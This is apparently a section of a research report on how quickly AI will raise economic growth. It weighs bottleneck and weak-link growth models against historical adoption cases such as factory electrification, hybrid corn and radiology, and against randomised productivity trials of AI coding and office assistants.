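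| Share of the job AI speeds up (*s*) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

When AI speeds up 80% of a job, extending a tenfold speedup to another tenth of the job helps more than raising the speedup to a hundredfold. Progress on the remaining steps matters more and more as further gains on the steps AI already does well soon stop mattering. In the last row, the limit disappears. People who predict slow diffusion expect the economy to stay in the upper rows for a long time, while those who predict explosive growth are thinking of the last row.

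The formula treats the list of steps as fixed, but the hospital could change the steps by hiring a second surgeon, or by no longer taking biopsies from patients whose scans are clear. Such changes raise the limit, but somebody has to think of them and carry them out, and diffusion theorists say this reorganisation takes a long time.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known small estimate of AI's effect on the economy comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain for the whole economy equals the share of the economy that a cost saving affects, multiplied by the size of the saving. The result is a change in total factor productivity (TFP), the efficiency with which an economy turns labour and capital into output. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026)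 writes the calculation as a product of four factors. With Acemoglu's inputs, they are:

- **Scope:** AI can affect tasks that account for just under 20% of what employers spend on wages.
- **Feasibility:** it will be profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- **Saving per task:** AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by about 27%.
- **Labour share:** labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, about 0.535.

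The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers the figure to 0.53%, because the early evidence on savings came from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites the two figures as his range.

This is the bottleneck formula with a very small *s*. Multiplying scope, feasibility and labour share gives the share of the economy's costs that AI affects, about 2.4%. A saving of 27% corresponds to a *k* of about 1.4, and the formula then gives 0.67%, nearly the same answer. Even if AI cut that 2.4% of costs to zero, the gain would be only 2.5%. The estimate is therefore low almost entirely because Acemoglu expects AI to reach so little of the economy in a decade.

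Later progress has put three of the four inputs in doubt. The scope figure rests on ratings from 2023, when language models mainly produced text, whereas GPT-6 Astra can also complete many professional tasks in real software. The saving per task is an average from two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, with models that companies have since replaced. The feasibility figure comes from a study of computer vision that used the prices of its time. As an illustration, if scope were 40%, feasibility 50% and the saving 50%, the product would be about 5.4% over ten years, eight times the original. In 2024, Aghion and Bunel reached a figure of similar size by questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives their estimate as 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu's.

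Test results are direct evidence about scope and some evidence about savings. Feasibility, however, depends on the cost to a firm of installing the AI, checking its work and insuring against its mistakes, and a better model only partly reduces these costs. Someone could therefore accept every benchmark result since 2024 and still defend Acemoglu's feasibility estimate of 23%.

The other main objection is that the multiplication leaves out some of AI's effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. The post argues that productivity growth might double if more scientific fields could make advances by using computing power. Hulten's theorem also works best for small changes, such as those a somewhat better office tool would bring over ten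 years, and is a poor guide to an economy in which machines do most of the work.

### Weak links in a growing economy

Jones and Tonetti give the most detailed recent version of the bottleneck argument. They call the bottlenecks "weak links", an idea that goes back to the O-ring theory of economic development, which is named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the shuttle's loss as the iconic illustration of the idea, because one faulty part destroyed the craft, however good the others were.

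Their central quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

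(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the upper limit is the same as in the bottleneck formula. A lower σ gives a smaller gain. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to GDP at σ = 1/2, and less at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do with a computer, and assume it earns a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in cognitive work would add 18% to GDP at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 1/2. At σ = 3/4, GDP would more than triple.

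The answer depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour and from the history of computers. The studies cover capital in general and find values between about 0.3 and 0.7, and σ in Jones and Tonetti's model should be lower than that. As for computers, a chip now has some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When something becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other things are probably holding output back. It is less certain that the same σ will apply to AI, because computers never did most of the tasks around them.

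The calculation is also pessimistic because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that cognitive workers replaced by machines produce nothing more. In practice, many would move to the remaining tasks, as people have done before.

Jones and Tonetti then let the economy grow. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research makes machines better and extends automation to more tasks. They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.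 (Infinite income is not a forecast. It marks the point where the model breaks down.)

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. By Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, at σ = 0.3, the threshold is an automation rate of about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks per year. They put the historical rate at 1.7% for American business, just below the threshold, and at 4% for the computer industry. Their phrase "remarkably slow" describes the pace at which growth accelerates more than the eventual outcome.

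The history in the paper supports the emphasis on *s* over *k*. If American firms had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. But nobody has records of which tasks firms automated in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate them, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The growth projections are also still changing. The March 2026 draft projects 9.6% growth in 2040 in the faster scenario, while *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response from July, cites 13%. The critic expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come earlier than the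 model allows.

### An economy without human bottlenecks

The argument for explosive growth starts from the bottom row of the table, where AI can do every task. Human labour normally limits growth because a country cannot build more workers the way it builds machines. If machines can do all the work, including building and improving machines, more machines produce more output, which can be used to build still more machines. Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth in this case, even with the low σ that makes their other results modest. They credit an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones with the same conclusion, that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

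If even 5% of tasks permanently need people, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output only about 3.6 times when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. After that, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In their slower scenario, this path is indistinguishable from full automation for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from today's growth statistics which one we are on.

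Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh turned the same distinction into scenarios in 2024. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate increasingly complex ones. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, machines eventually do them all. Wages may rise before then, as people become the scarce factor in the remaining tasks, but they collapse once those tasks run out. If there is no such limit, and enough work is very complex, people always have something valuable to do and wages can keep rising. Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI follows the first scenario. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises it as one in which machines eventually take over all the "bottleneck" tasks, those that must expand for growth to continue.

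Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has modelled the transition in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these allow AI to automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Adjustment costs limit how quickly the economy can reorganise. Users can change the assumptions in an online version to find out which ones matter, but a run that ends in explosive growth shows only what its assumptions imply.

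In some newer models, growth becomes explosive even though tasks are poor substitutes for each other. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that data lets machines take over tasks, and that using a machine for one task produces data that helps with related tasks. If all tasks are connected, even indirectly, machines eventually take over every one of them, whatever the value of σ. Narayanan similarly argues that AI now has to learn by doing, but he concludes that slow adoption holds AI back, while in their model each adoption makes the next one easier. They agree with him about the short run, in which machines may quickly take over a core of well-connected tasks while people still do most of the work elsewhere. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in its literature review, describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances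 fast enough.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a different last bottleneck, people checking machines' work. It argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would prevent infinite growth. This is right, but the bottleneck formula with *s* = 0.99 still allows a hundredfold gain, or about sevenfold at σ = 0.3. An economy seven times as large, with only oversight left for people to do, would hardly count as normal, so a bottleneck that prevents infinite growth can still allow an upheaval.

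### The drop-in worker

The models above describe the economy once AI can do the work, and mostly leave out the years of reorganisation that diffusion theorists emphasise. The main argument that reorganisation may take only a few years is the idea of the drop-in worker, popularised by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A firm that buys a chatbot has to work out what to do with it, whereas a new remote employee gets an email account, some documents and a manager, and works out the rest. An AI capable enough to be treated like that employee would need few complementary innovations, because firms have already made them for people.

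If an AI model can help with its own adoption, each improvement in the model also makes it easier to adopt. A strong model can read messy files, ask colleagues what they meant and learn the old software, so a firm has less need for the special product, clean data and trained users that a weak model requires. Earlier technologies such as the electric motor would then be misleading precedents, because a motor could not help redesign the factory.

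*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, translates the argument into their equations. In their model, a task uses capital, human labour or both, and human labour grows slowly. The reply suggests adding a third input, digital labour, which grows as fast as companies invest in it. It also points out that Jones and Tonetti have research improve all tasks through a single stock of ideas, whereas firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where improvements are worth most. The model also doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI. The reply acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

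Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for human workers that let firms skip evaluation and integration. In the hospital example, a sufficiently capable AI radiologist could adapt to the existing workflow, cope with images from old scanners and need no new skills from the staff. The comparison with an employee therefore holds for three of the five parts of fit with practice, but it fails for the other two, liability and rules. A hospital can hire a human radiologist within weeks because the law already specifies who may sign a report and insurers already know how to price the risk. An AI radiologist has no licence and cannot get one just by becoming more capable.

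Drop-in workers would therefore speed up adoption most where few rules restrict their use, as in software or marketing, and least in medicine, law or aviation. Even in software, a manager has to decide what to delegate and how much to trust the result. The argument makes a uniform delay of decades hard to believe, but some delay could remain.

### The assumption that separates the two sides

Both sides accept that output depends on whatever people still have to do, but they disagree about whether essential human tasks will remain, and for how long. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sport. Tasks can be hard to automate for different reasons. Rewiring needs a dexterous robot, while sports fans want to watch people. In medicine,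 the law requires a doctor to sign a scan report, even if a machine reads the scan better.

Only the first reason is about capability. A test could show that a robot can rewire a building, but no test of an AI system can show that patients will accept it or that a legislature will license it. Whether people will keep such limits or competition will weaken them depends more on politics and business than on technology, and none of the growth models shows which will happen.

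AGI, in the sense of AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is not a special point in any of these models. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive work goes further than that definition by assuming infinite productivity at all of it, and their preferred result is still only 18%. Growth explodes in their model when machines take over the last essential tasks, including the physical ones, and a system could meet every definition of AGI based on cognitive tests long before then. For a government concerned with growth or jobs, the share of remaining human work that machines take over each year would be a better guide than a declaration that AGI has arrived.

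Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because nearly every link has to improve to raise output, while breaking one can be enough to do damage. Jones's example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Similarly, the hospital needs the scan, the report, the biopsy and the surgeon to treat its patient, and an attacker who locks the patient's records can stop all four.

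## Case histories of adoption, from factory motors to radiology

Economic models do not establish how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on history, and in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they credit the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for their picture of how technologies spread. The older cases are useful because we know how they ended.

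### The electric motor

American factories probably first ran machines on electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share passed 50% around 1919, about 36 years after their first use, and was close to 80% in 1929.

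The delay came from how steam-powered factories worked, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes. A single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts connected these to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Owners organised the work as before, and in large factories steam was often still cheaper. Later, they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"), and eventually gave every machine its own motor ("unit drive").

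The largest gains came with unit drive. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that without heavy shafts overhead, firms could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. Materials moved faster, and firms could alter one department without stopping the others.

Owners had good reason to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose an old steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run and $30,000 a year to pay off. The owner saves money by keeping the old factory, because it is already paid for. Once it wears out, a new steam factory would also cost $30,000 a year to pay off, so the electric one would be cheaper, at $110,000 a year instead of $130,000. The price of electricity also contributed to the delay, along with the need to reorganise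 factories. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large power stations replaced small ones.

Manufacturing became only slightly more efficient in the twenty years when electric motors went from under 5% to over 50% of factory power. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose 12% between 1909 and 1919 and 72% in the following decade. In 1919, when motors already provided about half of factory power, an economist could still have concluded that electricity was a disappointment.

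New layouts explain only part of the boom of the 1920s, which David and Wright attribute to electrification combined with a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress restricted it permanently afterwards. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so firms hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright also find that industries that electrified more got more out of their buildings and machines, which supports the role of electricity. But we can't cleanly estimate from this history how long a factory needs to benefit from a motor.

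### Hybrid corn and compatibility

Hybrid corn, which farmers grow from seed produced by crossing different inbred lines, spread faster. It covered about 0.1% of American corn land in 1933 and 96% in 1960. But some regions were much quicker than others, and Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the data for each state and district. The standard formula for such a curve is

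share of corn land = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))),

where *t* is time in years, *K* is the ceiling that the share eventually reaches, *b* is the speed of the change, and *a* sets the date when it begins. If *b* is 1, the share goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years. If *b* is 0.5, this takes eight years.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains regional differences in the adoption of hybrid corn mainly by profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, partly because growing seasons differ, and seed companies started where they expected to sell the most. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their corn land by 1936, but parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Southern farmers could hardly have adopted them much sooner, because good hybrids for the South did not appear until the mid-1940s.

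Once farmers could buy suitable seed, the speed of adoption depended on how much they gained. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels on an acre that had produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that had produced 20. Regions with higher yields and more corn per farm therefore adopted hybrids faster. The share at which adoption levelled off varied for similar reasons. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but the share had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were so low and variable that the seed often didn't pay.

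Sociologists gave a different account. According to Living History Farm's *Diffusion of Information*, Bryce Ryan studied in the 1940s how Iowa farmers had learned about and adopted hybrid corn. Everett Rogers, another rural sociologist, generalised from such studies in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He argued that an innovation spreads faster if it has "compatibility", meaning that potential users see it as consistent with their values, past experience and needs. Hybrid corn was only partly compatible, because farmers could plant it with their old equipment but had to buy new seed every year instead of saving some of the harvest.

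Compatibility is close to what this report calls fit with practice. Its weakness is that people can nearly always find some incompatibility after an innovation has failed. Griliches tested one of the sociologists' explanations, differences in living standards, and found that they did not explain why some states changed faster. He thought such factors could show which farmer would change first but averaged out over a whole region. He also admitted that poor farmers and poor corn land were mostly in the same places, which made the effects of living standards and land quality hard to separate.

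Researchers still debate how far profitability explains the adoption of technology. *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* compares how American states took up hybrid corn, tractors, computers and treatments for heart attacks, and finds that some states were consistently receptive to new technology. The profitability of corn can't explain why a state's hospitals are quick to adopt a heart treatment, so anyone forecasting the spread of AI has to consider the adopting organisations as well as the expected profit.

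### Ding's theory of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding applies the argument to whole countries. Ding argues that a country becomes dominant by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals, even if the technology was invented elsewhere. Many scholars of international relations instead think a country becomes dominant by leading the newest industries.

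Ding's historical cases are the three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because machinery spread across many of its trades. In the second, Germany had more celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout its manufacturing. According to a *New Yorker* article quoted by Ding's publisher, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and seemed likely to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it failed because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

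The mechanism in all these cases is what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. Britain had mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures, and the United States later had computer science degrees. Ding believes the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that American policymakers worry too much about their inventions leaking to China. He would rather the United States keep admitting Chinese students who add to its supply of AI engineers.

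In a roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding should specify beforehand which institutions are effective, rather than infer it from the fact that diffusion happened. Ding replies that researchers can partly identify general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many fields mention them in patents. He concedes that he has not specified which forms of training work best.

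David Kang has a simpler explanation for Japan: its population was too small. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its economy reached 71% of the size of America's and its output per person about 85% of the American level. Japan came close, but that does not rule out Kang's explanation. By Ding's own estimate, Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the output per person to match America's total output. The case matters to the theory because Wei and Solingen regard it as strong evidence against the rival view that leading the newest industries is enough.

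If Ding is right, the "Manhattan Project-like program" that an American commission proposed for reaching AGI first is a poor economic strategy. His theory does not rule out a military advantage from being first, because an army could use a new weapon long before the technology had spread through the economy. The theory also assumes that engineers are scarce and that countries need many of them to adapt a technology to each industry. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers. A broad base of human engineers explains Ding's results, but that base would be less valuable if an AI could do the adapting.

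### Radiology

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five to ten years. He has since said that he spoke too broadly, CNN reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average income had risen 48% in ten years to $520,000.

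One reason is that the models perform worse in hospitals than in tests. Their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Developers tend to train them on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, and have few examples of rare conditions. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Most models also do only one task on one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

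Even an accurate model has to fit into the radiology department. Staff at a Swedish hospital, interviewed for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, complained about the cost of licences and hardware, slow procurement and obstruction by IT departments. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* followed one system's introduction and identified 56 barriers before it began, 55 during it and 82 afterwards. Nearly half of the barriers identified beforehand were organisational, such as a lack of training, while most of those identified during the introduction were technical. People who use a system every day notice more of its problems, so the final increase doesn't necessarily mean that things got worse.

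Liability is harder to overcome. Many American malpractice policies cover a diagnosis only if a doctor has reviewed it, because insurers fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Doctors also want to keep control. In a survey cited by *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, 84% of radiologists considered their own final review of AI readings essential. Payment is another obstacle, especially outside imaging. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that health systems often name lack of direct payment as a main barrier, even when insurers agree that a tool helps patients.

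Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. By the bottleneck formula, even instantaneous reading would let them handle at most 1.56 times as much work. The share may be higher for today's radiologists, as many now work remotely and rarely meet patients. Rising demand could absorb all of the extra capacity. When hospitals replaced film with digital images and results came back faster, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

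Some hospital managers think the law is the main thing protecting radiologists' jobs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that AI is not ready to replace them on any meaningful scale. If Katz is right, demand for radiologists is better evidence about regulation than about what AI can do. The case is also weak evidence about AGI because nearly all the models involved are narrow.

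### Mammograms and eye screening

Two regulated medical services show how much payment and liability matter for adoption. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying radiologists about $7 extra per screening if they used it. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of mammograms.

Patients gained little from this rapid adoption. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that introduced the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. The software may also have made doctors less careful. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without the prompts found 68%. Many seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image showed no cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. An adoption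 survey from 2010 would have made the software look like a great success because it would have measured use, not benefit to patients.

IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Unlike most radiology software, it may give a result without a doctor looking at the image. The FDA allows this only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and the system must refer patients to a specialist if their photographs are not sharp enough. The manufacturer compensates the clinic for harm from a wrong result, provided the clinic has followed the rules. So liability need not prevent automation if the task is narrow enough for the manufacturer to accept the risk. A general model that can read any image would be harder to insure this way, because nobody could list in advance all the situations it might face.

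### Software

AI has spread fastest in software development. In a 2026 interview, Mounk and Narayanan agree that AI can now write code extremely well, and Narayanan says it already writes most code. This happened within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release. Programmers can often find mistakes by running the code, and can undo them easily before customers see the product. They need no licence to use AI, and it runs on the computers they already have. These advantages are smaller for a program that controls an aircraft or moves money between banks, where testing is expensive and a mistake can be disastrous.

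Narayanan says that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, though perhaps more slowly than before. He explains this by dividing their work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking, maintaining and answering for the result. AI has taken over much of the writing, and the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved. If they had stayed the same size, instantaneous writing would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast. (Whether developers actually work faster with AI is a question for controlled trials.)

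Yascha Mounk, who interviewed him, suspects that the division reflects an early stage of the technology. AI agents might learn to judge which problems are worth solving and to test code against a company's needs. New companies might also organise around AI from the start, whereas old ones struggle to change. The history of electrification offers some support for this, because unit drive became common when firms built new factories in the 1920s. If Mounk is right, AI's large share of today's code might resemble electric motors' large share of factory power in 1919, with most of the gains still to come.

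| Case | Extent of use | What helped | What limited use or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology models | About half of US radiologists use some AI | Scans were already digital | Accuracy at new hospitals, workflow, liability |
| Mammogram software | About 74% of US mammograms in 2010 | Extra payment from Medicare | No additional cancers found, misplaced trust |
| Autonomous eye screening | Only eligible patients with good photographs | Manufacturer accepts liability | Narrow conditions of approval |
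| Software development | AI writes most code, according to Narayanan | Cheap testing, few legal restrictions | Deciding what to build, checking and answering for it |

Accuracy alone would not have predicted these differences. Radiologists widely adopted mammogram software because they were paid to use it, even though it did not help, while adoption of more accurate modern models has to wait for insurers to cover them. Facebook and Instagram face few of the legal constraints that hospitals do, and machines make 94% and 98% of their content moderation decisions, respectively, according to Mousa. A government that wants to know where AI will soon change people's work would learn more from sector rules and payment systems than from a general test of capability.

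### How far the precedents apply to AI

These cases are few, and writers chose them knowing how they ended. Most technologies known to have transformed whole economies have long histories, since a transformation of that size takes time to recognise. The category is also uncertain, and David and Wright worry that with lists of general-purpose technologies now running from the waterwheel to the internet, the concept "may be getting out of hand". The cases also involve people who chose to adopt something, so they are little help in estimating how soon a criminal could misuse a new capability.

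The delays vary too much for an average to be useful. Motors took 36 years to supply half of factory power, mammogram software took 12 years from approval to reach 74% of screenings, and AI came to write most code in less than four years. It makes more sense to ask which causes of delay apply to AI.

Firms adopting AI mostly don't face a cost like that of replacing old factories. They can use AI over the internet on their existing computers, so they don't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. AI companies need expensive data centres, but their customers don't have to build them. Firms still have to reorganise, since someone must decide which work to delegate to AI and who checks it. But changing an office procedure is usually faster than building a factory, so this delay will probably be shorter for office work than it was for factory motors.

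A radiology model may still need retraining or retesting for each new hospital, much as breeders had to develop corn for each region. A model as adaptable as a drop-in worker would shorten the delay this causes, so general capability affects how fast AI spreads but doesn't determine it. Licensing, liability and payment remain obstacles even for a general system, but governments can remove them quickly when they want to, as Medicare showed in 2001.

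AI would clearly differ from the electric motor if firms made large productivity gains without reorganising, since factories that kept their old shafts gained little from electricity. It would differ from hybrid corn if one model worked equally well in hundreds of hospitals without local retraining. It would count against Ding's theory if countries with few engineers caught up because AI did the engineering. If companies produced and maintained much more software with far fewer engineers, AI would be handling decisions and delivery as well as writing code. The equivalent sign in radiology would be a fall in the number of radiologists while the number of scans kept rising. If that fall followed a change in the law, it would support Katz's view that regulation was the main obstacle, but if the law stayed the same, better AI would be the more likely cause.

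## Controlled experiments on what AI adds to real work

American factories changed their motors, layouts and hiring practices in the same decade, so historians cannot say how much effect electricity had by itself. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance determines which people or tasks get AI, so any systematic difference in the results is due to AI. They are therefore the best way to find out whether high benchmark scores carry over to work, at least for the people, tools and workplaces studied.

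### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Early trials with programmers were encouraging. In one, developers with an AI assistant finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models are trained on. Studies inside firms often count lines of code or the number of changes, and AI can increase both without developers getting more done.

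*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that avoided both problems. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, developers couldn't inflate AI's apparent benefit by splitting one task into three. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could ignore the AI when they thought it wouldn't help.

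The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The developers knew their projects well, the codebases averaged 1.1 million lines, and the projects had strict standards for contributions. An AI model that writes good code in general may still not meet a particular project's standards. The sample was also small, with 16 people, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The trial showed that a strong coding model could slow down experts on familiar code, but not that it would slow down beginners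 or anyone starting a new program.

### Why the follow-up trial was hard to run

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

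METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial measures no saving.

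METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, although it says this kind of selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have put some people off. Task time was also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial provides little evidence of how much more.

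Surveys are easier to run but less trustworthy. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and AI was slowing its participants down. They may have been right, since they were different people answering a different question. But self-reports are weak evidence for a threefold speed-up, because developers in the first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

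### Office workers with Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into the programs office workers use for email, documents and meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested it on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave licences to a random half of its participants for six months and let them decide how much to use the tool. Microsoft, which employs most of the researchers, recorded how long people spent on each activity but not what they wrote.

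Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of an average of 11.7. Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They assume that a licence saved time only for the workers it turned into regular users, a little over a third of the total. The 1.3-hour figure is the relevant one for a firm that wants to know what it would gain by handing out licences. Regular users may also have finished documents 5 to 25% faster, though the evidence for this is weaker.

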